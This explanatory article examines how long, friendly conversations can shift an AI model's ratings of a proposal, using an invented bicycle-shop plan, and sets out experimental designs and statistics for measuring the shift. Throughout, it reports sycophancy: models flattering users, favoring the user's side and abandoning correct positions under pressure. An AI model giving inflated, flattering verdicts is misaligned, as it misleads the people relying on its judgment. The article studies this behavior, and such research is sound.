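# How conversation length and rapport change an AI model's evaluative judgments, and how to check for it

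## How a conversation can change a model's verdict

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for judgments as well as facts, like whether an essay is good, an argument holds up, or a business idea will make money. The same model can judge the same idea differently depending on what came before the question. A plan that gets a high mark at the end of a long, friendly conversation may get a middling one when somebody pastes it into a new chat. Working out which mark to trust takes some work, because the two conversations differ in many ways at once.

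### What the model reads at each turn

A chat model's behavior comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so while a colleague who listens to a plan for an hour forms an opinion along the way, the model has nowhere to keep one. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news site Transformer, says that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

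So how can a reply at turn 40 take account of something the user wrote at turn 3? The software around the model sends it again. Each time the user submits a message, that software assembles the transcript from the first message to the newest and feeds it to the model, which produces one reply. The software adds the reply to the transcript and waits. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer always sends the full history. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the transcript between requests. That changes where the text sits, but it is still input.)

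According to the same guide, a developer can write the earlier assistant messages instead of using Claude's own replies. If a transcript contains an assistant message praising a plan, the next reply depends on that message whether or not a model wrote it.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, a test of how well models hold a correct position through a long argument, write the process as a function:

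$$y_t = M(h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} = (u_1, y_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $u$ stands for the user's messages, $y$ for the model's replies, and $h_{t-1}$ for everything visible when the model writes reply number $t$. The output also involves some randomness, which matters below. The thanks at turn 4 and the joke at turn 15 are inputs to the rating at turn 40, just as the plan is. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, every token can attend to every other token in the input of a transformer, the design behind these models. The joke can therefore affect the rating, but one has to measure whether it does, and by how much.

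When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in, some products replace the early turns with a summary, a practice Anthropic calls compaction. Many assistants also have a "memory", a store of notes that the software can add to later chats without changing the model's weights.

Continual learning would be a bigger change, because the model's weights would update as people use it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an operator can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A new chat with such a model might still carry traces of an earlier one, which can't happen when the weights are fixed and no notes are stored.

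### A plan to open a shop

Suppose a user who works in the accounts department of an insurance company wants to quit and open a shop that sells and repairs secondhand bicycles. The user discusses this with a chat assistant in a pleasant conversation of forty turns, a turn being one message and its reply. The user often thanks the assistant, complains about a manager, describes learning to mend wheels as a child, and tries out puns for the shop's name. At turn 12 the user mentions that a partner's salary covers the household bills. At turn 22 the assistant calls the plan "really well thought through". At turn 40 the user pastes in a one-page version of the plan and asks for a rating out of 10, and the assistant gives it an 8. The next day the user pastes the same page into a new chat, asks the same question and gets a 5.

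The page is the *proposal*, which can be anything somebody wants judged, such as a plan, an argument, a draft, a piece of code, or a course of action. The 8 and the 5 are *verdicts*. A verdict can also be a yes or no, or a choice between options.

*Context* means all the text a model reads before it answers, including the system prompt (instructions the service's operator puts before the conversation), earlier messages, any documents, and stored notes about the user. A *fresh context* is a new session that holds only the proposal and the question about it.

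Telling the assistant to forget everything so far and rate the plan objectively does not create a fresh context, because the forty turns are still in the input. For this reason, *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), which tests whether models recover after a user has pushed a wrong answer, treats an instruction to ignore earlier messages and a clean context as separate conditions. A new chat may not be fresh either, if the service inserts a stored profile of the user. Similarly, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reads a file of standing notes at the start of every conversation.

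The fresh session also has to contain the whole proposal. If the user's last message had been "So what would you give it?", sending it alone would have given the model no plan to evaluate. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, compared answers to the last message of 180 conversations with and without the earlier messages, and estimated that 44.7% differed enough to change what the user might do. Answers based on the whole conversation also satisfied the request better on average. Much of the difference presumably comes from missing information, which isn't evidence of bias.

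The *verdict shift* is the average verdict after a conversation minus the average verdict on the same proposal in a fresh context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, have a convenient notation for this sort of change. They write $p(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ after context $c$, and $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ for the same thing with no accumulated context. If $x$ is the plan together with the request for a rating, then

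$$\text{verdict shift} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, c] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \varnothing]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. Say the user asks for the turn-40 rating twenty times from the identical transcript and gets an average of 7.8, then opens twenty new chats and gets an average of 5.6. The shift is +2.2, somewhat less than the gap of 3 between the original pair of numbers. Had the forty turns dwelt on everything that could go wrong with a bicycle shop, the shift might well have been negative.

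In measurable terms, *rapport* is the accumulated signs of a friendly relationship in the transcript: thanks, praise, personal disclosure, and shared jokes. This definition leaves open whether the model has anything like a feeling about the user. It also makes rapport easy to manipulate in an experiment, since those signs can be added or removed. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) added sentences such as "Your guidance has shaped my thinking" to its test questions to signal a relationship between user and model.

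*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. It is a property of the model's output, whereas rapport is part of the input, so either can occur without the other. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish excessive agreement and flattery from excessive mirroring of a user's point of view. They find that context often makes models more sycophantic.

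Warmth alone does not count as sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test built on simulated conversations, scores the two separately because a test that penalizes any acknowledgment of feelings rewards models for being cold. An assistant can be kind without flattering the bicycle enthusiast by telling him or her that leaving a steady job is frightening and then giving the plan a 5.

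### What could explain the difference

At least seven things could lie behind the 8 and the 5.

- The conversation may contain new facts or arguments that the one-page plan leaves out, such as the partner's salary.
- The position of the plan differs, since it comes at the end of a very long text in one case and near the start of a short one in the other.
- The sheer length of the conversation may affect the rating, whatever the forty turns happen to be about.
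- Rapport may raise the rating, with the thanks and the jokes making a discouraging number a less likely continuation of the transcript.
- The model's earlier praise is in the transcript under the assistant's name, and a 5 would sit badly with "really well thought through".
- Persona drift may have set in, meaning that over the conversation the replies moved away from the assistant character the developer trained and toward, say, a fellow enthusiast.
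- Chance variation may account for some or all of the gap, because models generate text partly at random and can give two ratings to one plan in one context.

New facts, broadly defined to include sound new arguments, are the only good reason for a different verdict. Pulipaka and colleagues use the same distinction in their scoring. A model should revise its position when new facts or reasoning warrant it, but not because the user insists, is upset or claims authority. If the partner's salary does cover the bills, a failed shop would cost the household much less than the one-page plan suggests, and the 8 may be the better-informed verdict. The other six explanations, including rapport with the owner, do not change the plan or make the bicycle shop more likely to cover its rent.

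The invented conversation has nearly all of these features at once, since it is long, friendly and full of facts, and it contains praise from the assistant. Subtracting one rating from the other gives only the combined effect of these features. Some of them may push the rating in opposite directions, so the gap could be small even if rapport has a large effect.

Chance can also change a verdict, and it is probably the easiest cause to forget. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran the same scenarios with the same models, the pass-or-fail result changed in about a quarter of the pairs. That figure overstates how much the models vary on their own, because a second model played the user and caused most of the divergence between runs. Still, one score of 8 and one of 5 are weak evidence that anything other than chance changed the verdict.

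### Who is affected

People who seek advice are the obvious group. Someone thinking about quitting a job is likely to talk it through at length before asking for a verdict, and the evidence in such cases is soft. In the conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues simulated, the models behaved sycophantically in 56% of those about work and careers, on average, against 30% of those about science and technology. They suggest that technical subjects give a model checkable facts to hold on to. (They wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so 56% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary chats.)

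Researchers and companies use models as judges, and many of the verdicts go to a program instead of directly to a person. The program sends the model some output, asks for a score, and records it. The rest of the judge's context depends on the pipeline's design. Tang and colleagues gave their judge only the current exchange and the facts needed to score it, even when the argument under study had run for twenty turns. Pulipaka and colleagues had their judge read whole transcripts because it had to score the whole conversation. A pipeline that grades a hundred essays in a single session is riskier, because the model grades essay 60 with the previous fifty-nine essays and its own verdicts on them in context.

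When an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files) reviews code it has just written, its whole working history is in context, including its reasons for thinking the approach was good. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, recommends a fresh context for code review because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The new context contains the changes and the review criteria, but not the reasoning that led to the changes. This is practitioners' advice rather than an experimental result, but models now review a lot of work. Anthropic was already running an automated reviewer on nearly every proposed code change at the company when it published *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, though it left approval to humans.

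### Why tests made of single questions miss the problem

The usual way to test a model is to ask it a question in an empty context and score the answer. Jain and colleagues point out that sycophancy tests have often worked this way, sometimes with one follow-up such as "Are you sure?" These exchanges are very short and include no rapport or history of praise, so a model could do perfectly well on such a test and still give the bicycle shop an 8.

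Longer tests reveal failures that short ones cannot. Pulipaka and colleagues ran conversations of five user messages and five replies, and identified the sentence that most clearly showed each sycophantic failure. Only 6% of those sentences were in the first reply, the only one a single-question test would include. They acknowledge that the clearest failure need not be the earliest, so some failures may have begun sooner. Tang and colleagues ran conversations of up to 25 turns. Depending on the model and the type of question, the model had abandoned the correct position in between 0% and 57% of conversations by turn 5, and in between 20% and 97% by turn 25.

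A running total like that can only go up, and a model that faces 25 challenges has more chances to give way than one that faces five. The simulated users in that test also argued stubbornly for something false, which is very different from forty turns of thanks and puns. The results show that a short test can miss a great deal, but not that friendliness changes a rating. Geng and colleagues did find, though, that models' stated beliefs could shift without anyone arguing with them, after the models had simply read documents on a topic.

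## Designing the comparison between a long conversation and a fresh one

To find out how the forty turns affected the bicycle shop's rating, an experimenter must change only the conversation history. Pasting the same page into two chats mostly achieves this, but other things can change unnoticed.

Providers update models without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, so it is safer to request a dated version and run all the conditions on the same day. Kaplan also trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and found that the damage was plain in the model's answers when reasoning was switched off but hardly showed when it reasoned step by step first. If a product reasons at length in one chat and answers at once in another, the two ratings may differ for that reason alone.

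Slightly rewording the question can also change a verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models pick the better of two answers, then repeated the test with a reworded prompt that meant the same thing. The majority choice changed in 25% of cases. The page, the question and the scale should therefore be identical, character for character, in every condition.

### Asking on a copy

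Suppose the user asks for a rating at turns 10, 20, 30 and 40 of one chat. By turn 40 the transcript contains three earlier ratings, and the model may stay close to them. To avoid this, the experimenter can copy the transcript at each of these turns, ask for the rating in the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The transcript is the model's only record of the conversation, so these ratings don't affect its later answers in the original chat.

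Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark of how a model's manner changes during long programming sessions, call this procedure "snapshot-then-probe", a probe being a test question. Let $c^{(a)}_{1:t}$ be the history in condition $a$ up to step $t$, and let $p_i$ be wording number $i$ of probe $p$. The model $M$ produces the reply

$$r^{(a)}_{t,p,i} = M\left(c^{(a)}_{1:t} \oplus \text{FRAME} \oplus p_i\right)$$

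where $\oplus$ joins texts end to end and FRAME is a fixed passage asking the model to set the programming aside for a moment. Another model then scores each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it keeps to the usual manner of an assistant. With $\bar J$ as the average score over the wordings and $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of probes, the *drift gap* is

$$\Delta(t, M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \left[ \bar J^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar J^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p} \right]$$

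"Filler" is meaningless text as long as the real session. A positive gap means replies after the real session are further from the usual manner.

The shop plan needs only one probe, the page with the request for a rating, and the reply is already a number, so no second model has to score it. The verdict shift reverses the drift gap's order of subtraction, taking the fresh-context rating from the rating after the real history, so a positive number means a higher rating after the conversation. More importantly, the verdict shift includes any effect of length because it compares the real history with a fresh context, whereas the drift gap excludes that effect by comparing the real history with filler.

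The framing passage is probably best left out when the aim is to measure a verdict. The user at turn 40 did not tell the assistant to set anything aside, and an instruction to do so might weaken the influence under study.

The copies also take fairly little extra computation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which software adds a yes-or-no question to a copy of the context of a model that someone is trying to persuade. Several questions can run from one copy at the same time, and the server processes the shared conversation only once, so twenty ratings after a forty-turn chat need not take twenty times as much computation as one.

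### Which histories to compare

Each condition in the experiment is called an *arm*. Comparing the arm that has the real conversation with the arm that has a fresh context measures the total shift in the model's judgments. Separating the causes of that shift requires further arms with *control histories*, which are artificial earlier conversations that match the real one in length but lack the feature under test.

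| Arm | What comes before the plan | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Nothing | Baseline for the total shift |
| Filler | Meaningless text with the same length and number of turns | With fresh: length and position together |
| Neutral task | A businesslike conversation about something else | With filler: having a meaningful conversation at all |
| Warm, no new facts | Thanks, jokes and stories that have no bearing on the plan | With neutral task: rapport |
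| Facts, no warmth | The partner's salary and other relevant facts, stated flatly | With neutral task: information |
| Real | The forty turns as they happened | With fresh: everything together |

The neutral arm is useful even when there is already a filler arm, because meaningless text is unusual input for a model, and a rating might differ after it simply because every other history makes sense. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the models' manner about as much as the real session did, which they could not have learned from filler alone. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of where sycophancy comes from, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) controlled for length with 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions and answers about math, science and programming. They also gave models a profile describing the wrong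 user, which separates the effect of knowing about this particular person from the effect of having any profile in the context.

The warm arm should contain no opinion from the assistant about the plan. If the assistant has already called the plan "really well thought through", nobody could tell whether a higher rating came from the friendliness or from the model's own earlier praise.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, show how to remove the assistant's words from a transcript. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the model write the last one again. Because this also makes the history much shorter, they ran another version that repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the average task score by 0.069 on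 a scale from 0 to 1, and the long ones raised it by 0.068, so the shorter history doesn't explain the gain. The tasks were things like programming and arithmetic, with the requirements arriving a piece at a time. The figures therefore don't measure how praise affects a rating, though the same editing method works for studying that too.

### Warmth and new facts

The most informative four arms cross warmth with new facts:

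| | No new facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Businesslike talk on another subject | The facts, stated flatly |
| **Warm** | Friendly talk with no bearing on the plan | The same facts in friendly talk |

Write $\bar y_{wf}$ for the average rating in a cell, with $w = 1$ for warmth and $f = 1$ for new facts. Without new facts, the effect of warmth is $\bar y_{10} - \bar y_{00}$. With them, it is $\bar y_{11} - \bar y_{01}$. The difference between these effects is the *interaction*:

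$$I = (\bar y_{11} - \bar y_{01}) - (\bar y_{10} - \bar y_{00})$$

If $I$ is zero, the effects of warmth and facts add up, but some evidence suggests they may not. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on its own, but by only 1.82 points when the context also included a long conversation in that user's voice.

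*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used GPT-4o to rewrite assistant replies in warm and cold versions that kept the facts, and the researchers checked 100 of the rewrites by hand. Although that study had a different purpose, the same approach should work for writing the four histories, applied to both sides of the conversation. Someone who doesn't know the experiment's purpose could then list the facts in each version to see whether the lists match.

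Some details build rapport and are also relevant to the evaluation. The partner's salary is a personal disclosure, but it is also the best argument for the plan. Even the story about mending wheels as a child is evidence that the owner can mend wheels. A story about a childhood holiday would be safer for the warm arm without new facts. The neutral arm with new facts can just state that the owner has repaired wheels since childhood.

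*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, held the facts fixed in a similar way. It took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, and split them into short segments. In one arm, the model under test received the segments in order, with neutral acknowledgments in between. In another, a second model played the poster and told the story in conversation. After the conversation, the models rated the poster as less likely to be at fault.

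In their results, the conversation made verdicts less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not, so average accuracy changed little for most models. An experimenter who looked only at average accuracy could have missed the consistent shift in the user's favor. It therefore helps to report the direction of the shift and to test both weak and good plans.

You can also give both arms the same information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits a complete instruction into pieces, where the first gives the main aim and each later one adds a detail. The model gets the same information either all at once or over several turns. Similarly, you could include the partner's salary alongside the plan in the fresh context, and compare that with the arm that states the facts over many turns.

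### Real conversations and written ones

In a live conversation, the user and the model react to each other, so two runs soon diverge, and a warm run may differ from a neutral one in much more than warmth. Pre-written histories avoid this because every model reads the same text, and the experimenter can compare ratings of the same proposal across arms. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models under 13 conditions this way. They call the approach *off-policy*, which here means that the model answers after a history it didn't write.

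The drawback of a written history is that it doesn't change in response to the model being tested. A model that would have questioned the rent at turn 5 may instead be given a history in which its own reply at that turn doesn't question it. Ding and colleagues gave all 23 models they compared the same session, written by Claude. They acknowledge that for the models from other companies this shows how another model's manner carries over, and that they have not tested all 23 on sessions the models wrote themselves. Jain and colleagues had people talk to GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and then gave those conversations to other models too.

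In *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' performance in single-turn and multi-turn settings, using a weaker model for the earlier replies changed the models' scores but usually not their ranking. So when the earlier replies come from another model, a comparison between conditions is probably more reliable than the exact size of a measured shift.

Editing a real transcript is a compromise because the user's messages may no longer fit the assistant's replies. Li and colleagues changed the assistant's replies but kept the user's recorded messages, though a real user might have responded differently to "Acknowledged." For the shop plan, it is reasonable to use the actual conversation as the real arm and edit it to make the control arms. Comparisons should then take into account that the real arm contains the model's own replies and the control arms contain altered ones.

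### Choosing a scale

A yes-or-no question, such as "Should I open this shop?", is simple to score. In *AMEL*, a study of how a run of earlier verdicts affects the next one, Sid-Ali (2026) asked each question ten times per condition and used the change in the share of one answer as a bias score. This kind of score can miss a shift when the model is very sure of its answer. If the model says yes twenty times out of twenty in both the long and the fresh conversations, the long conversation could have made it much more favorable without changing any of its answers.

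Some interfaces give the probability of each possible next token, so an experimenter can read the probability of "yes" directly. This may help less than hoped, because 83.3% of such readings in *Implicit Beliefs* were close to a firm yes or a firm no. Samanta and colleagues also used token probabilities, with lettered answer options. They asked the question several times, rotating the answers through the positions, because models tend to favor particular positions in a list.

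A rating from 0 to 10 can pick up smaller changes if it has room to move. The answers in Yagubyan's tests averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so friendliness could hardly have raised them. A middling plan, like the one for the bicycle shop, leaves more room for the rating to rise.

In a pairwise comparison, the model chooses between two proposals. Yagubyan found that models often picked a winner even when they had rated the two almost equally, with an average gap of 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. One of the two models also preferred the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions, so the order has to alternate. Still, a pairwise question can reveal favoritism that ratings can't. If a friendly chat raises the rating of every business plan by two points, the model has become more lenient in general, but if the user's plan now beats a stranger's plan that it used to lose to, the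 model has come to favor the user's plan. For the shop, a rating from 0 to 10 is a good main measure, with a pairwise question as a supplement.

### Asking more than once

Chance variation in a model's verdicts can be large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), models judged one set of conversations three times, and the most consistent model gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority across all 50. Those pairs were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with a clearer winner would need fewer runs.

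Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, doesn't guarantee identical results. Li and colleagues took 60 edits that had made a large difference and ran each three times at temperature zero. Only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) every time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing models, advises against changing the temperature because doing so can distort what one is measuring. For example, the model might give the shop a 7 in 55% of runs and a 5 in the other 45%, for an average of 6.1. If a joke in the history reversed those percentages, the average would fall to 5.9. At temperature zero, the model might go from always giving a 7 to always giving a 5, and a shift of 0.2 would look like a shift of 2. It is better to keep the temperature that users get and average over many runs.

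### The shop plan in numbers

Suppose an experimenter collects 20 ratings in each of four arms. The numbers here are invented and separate from the earlier averages. The mean rating is 5.2 in a fresh context, 5.4 after filler, 6.9 after a warm conversation without new facts, and 7.4 after the real conversation. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary around their mean, is 1.0 in every arm.

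The *standard error* shows how far a difference between two means is likely to be off by chance. For arms $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.32$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of ratings. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.62 points, on either side of the difference.

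| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Filler minus fresh | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.8 |
| Warm minus fresh | +1.7 | +1.1 to +2.3 |
| Real minus fresh | +2.2 | +1.6 to +2.8 |
| Warm minus filler | +1.5 | +0.9 to +2.1 |
| Real minus warm | +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.1 |

The real conversation clearly raised the rating, and so did the warm one, even compared with filler. The effect of length is uncertain and could be zero or as large as 0.8. Kaplan argues that anyone who reports no change should say how big a change the test could have missed, and the interval shows this here.

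The difference between the real and warm conversations is also unsettled. If the true difference were 0.5, the experimenter would need about 63 ratings per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The total of 2.2 can't reliably be divided into 0.2 for length, 1.5 for warmth and 0.5 for facts. Those steps would add up to 2.2 whatever the causes were, because the intermediate means cancel out. The last step also includes the assistant's praise at turn 22 and every other difference between the warm and real histories. The size of each step also depends on the order in which the factors are added. Suppose an arm with facts and no warmth averaged 6.8. Facts would then seem to add 1.4 points to the filler rating, compared with 0.5 to the warm rating. Adding 1.4 for facts and 1.5 for warmth to the filler rating would predict 8.3 for the real conversation, well above the actual 7.4.

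The shifts are also not independent, because all the comparisons with the fresh arm use the same 20 fresh ratings. If those ratings happened to be low, all of those shifts would be too high.

The two-by-two design deals with the problem of order but needs more data. With 20 ratings in each cell, the interaction has a standard error of 0.45, because it combines four uncertain means. Reducing that to 0.32 takes 40 ratings per cell. The estimate of warmth's average effect across the arms with and without new facts is more precise, with a standard error of 0.22 at 20 ratings per cell, or 80 in total.

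Kaplan recommends a quick check, the *null test*, which compares two separate samples from the same condition. Two sets of 20 fresh ratings should have nearly the same mean. If one averages 5.2 and the other 6.7, something has probably changed between them, such as the model version or a stored profile.

### More than one conversation

The results so far concern one conversation about one shop, no matter how many ratings the experimenter collects. To learn how friendly conversations affect ratings in general, the experimenter needs many such conversations and must treat each conversation, rather than each rating, as the unit of analysis.

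Say there are $J$ conversations, each about a different plan. For conversation $j$, the experimenter averages the ratings after the conversation and subtracts the average fresh rating of the same plan, which gives a shift $d_j$. The estimate and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} d_j, \qquad \text{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{J}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the shifts. Subtracting within each plan is called *pairing*. It removes the variation that comes from some plans being better than others, since a poor plan tends to get a low rating in both arms. In an example Miller works through, where scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Averaging repeated answers helps further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where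 the standard error is 4% with pairing alone and 1 to 2% with pairing and averaging together.

Another invented example shows why individual replies can't be the unit of analysis. It has 30 conversations, with 20 ratings per arm in each. Individual ratings again have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the true shift varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.2. The correct standard error of the average shift is about 0.23. Treating the 600 ratings in each arm as independent would give 0.06, which greatly overstates the precision. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same conversations would reduce the correct standard error only to 0.22, whereas doubling the number of conversations would reduce it to 0.16.

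The same problem comes up in published work. Sid-Ali's study has 7,631 bias scores, but because scores from the same model resemble one another, Sid-Ali estimates that the full set carries about as much information as 339 independent scores. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and counts the six as one unit. In their tests of single edited replies, Li and colleagues averaged the effects within each conversation, then weighted every conversation equally.

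### How a comparison goes wrong

A common mistake is to paraphrase the proposal. Suppose the user can't find the one-page plan and instead types "I want to leave my insurance job and open a secondhand bicycle shop" into the new chat. Without the rent, prices and opening hours, the fresh rating might drop to 4.1. The shift would then look like 3.3 instead of 2.2, and part of it would come from the missing detail. Pasting in a summary the assistant wrote at turn 40 has a different flaw, because the summary may reflect the enthusiasm of the conversation. Using several wordings of a plan is fine as long as every arm includes all of them.

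Relying on one rating from each chat is just as common. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the scores are also roughly normal, a gap of 2 points or more would appear in about 16% of pairs even if the conversation had no effect. Conversely, if the long conversation raised ratings by 2.2 points on average, the fresh rating would still equal or exceed the long conversation's in about 6% of pairs, and the user would conclude that nothing was wrong.

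The averages should also exclude the original 8 and 5. The user became suspicious because the gap was large, and large gaps are partly luck, so new ratings will tend to show a smaller one.

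## Separating the effects of position and length

The two chats differ in both where the bicycle shop plan appears and how much text surrounds it. Position is easier to test, at least when the model has to choose between two things.

### The order-swap test

*Position bias* is a change in a verdict caused by where an item appears in the text. A model choosing between two options may favor the one it reads first or the one it reads second. A model reading a long input may use the beginning and end better than the middle.

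To detect a preference for one slot, ask the same question with the options in both orders. Say the experimenter wants to know whether the friendly conversation makes the assistant prefer the bicycle shop to a stranger's plan for a café. The model chooses between them 20 times in each order, in a fresh context and again on copies of the conversation at turn 40. With invented numbers:

| | Shop wins when shown first | Shop wins when shown second | Average | Advantage of coming first |
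|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 15 of 20 (75%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 60% | 15 points |
| After the forty turns | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 80% | 10 points |

If $p_1$ is the shop's share of wins when it comes first and $p_2$ its share when it comes second, the last two columns are

$$\text{average} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad \text{advantage of coming first} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

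An experimenter who happened to show the shop second in the fresh chat and first in the long one would see it go from 45% to 90%, and would blame the conversation for all 45 points. Averaged over both orders, the rise is 20 points. (The standard error of that rise is about 10 points, so a real test would need more runs.)

Averaging the results from both orders removes any advantage a plan gets from its position. It doesn't remove effects that follow the plan into either position, such as a preference for longer or smoother text. Chance variation also remains, as does any favoritism toward the user, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. If a model responds only to order, averaging hides the problem. A model that always picks the first plan will pick the shop's plan 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, and the 50% average looks the same as a tie between two equally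 good plans.

When a model rates a single plan, there is no first or second option, but the prompt may list the possible scores with a description of each. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of this list can also bias the score. The paper's remedy is to rotate the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which takes ten orderings for a five-point scale. For measuring a verdict shift, using the same order in every arm may be enough, since a constant bias cancels when one arm's score is subtracted from another's.

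### Position bias in recent judges

In early studies of language models as judges, 25% to 50% of verdicts changed when the two answers traded places, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The paper measures this *flip rate* for 16 of the 21 models it tests, which were released up to March 2026. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, a collection of ordinary chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness. These tests differ from the early ones, so the numbers don't show exactly how much models have improved.

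The size of the position effect also varies widely between models. On MT-Bench, the advantage of one slot over the other, on the same scale as in the table above, was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it, which could affect the results. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent model when they repeated a question, so a test that only repeated questions in the same order would have made it look like the best judge.

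A small average advantage for one position can hide many flips, because a model may favor the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. It makes sense to also report the flip rate and compare it with how often the verdict changes when the model sees the same order twice, so that ordinary randomness isn't counted as position bias.

A figure published for one task may not hold for the same model on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an advantage of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results for the same model on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Its choice depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it picked the summary shown second both times, and in only 1 it picked the summary shown first both times. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second item on SummEval, although it had favored the first answer on most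 of Yagubyan's questions.

*DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting position bias, also describes order sensitivity as varying with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. It is therefore most troublesome for middling plans like the bicycle shop, where the verdict could go either way.

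### The place of a passage in a long text

The early finding about long inputs is called "lost in the middle". According to Sid-Ali's summary, models attend disproportionately to the beginning and end of an input and do worse with the material in between.

The shop plan comes right before the question at turn 40, so the model should be unlikely to miss it. The model is most likely to miss the partner's salary, which was mentioned at turn 12. Because the salary is the best argument for the plan, its position might lower the rating.

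The influence of earlier turns does not necessarily follow the same pattern. Sid-Ali placed five turns with mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end, or scattered through a fifty-turn history whose other verdicts were balanced. In two small models, the effect on the next verdict was nearly the same wherever the turns were placed, between 0.36 and 0.39 in size on a scale where 1 would be a complete reversal. A passage in the middle may be hard for a model to use as evidence and still affect its verdict.

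Separating the effects of position and length requires two filler arms. One puts the filler before the plan, and the other puts it between the plan and the question. Both arms have the same total length, so a difference between their results comes from the plan's position or from its distance to the question, which changes with position. Any difference from a fresh context that both arms share is the effect of length.

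### Length with nothing in it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length almost in isolation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models could usually solve and inserted irrelevant text between the problem and the question. They separately asked the model to recite the problem word for word, to check that it could still find it.

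When inputs were padded with filler to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces. In one example, the problem stated that $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model worked out that $x_2$ was 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it could not find $x_3$ because it lacked the value of $x_2$. Placing the problem immediately before the question did not prevent the decline, and neither did masking the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

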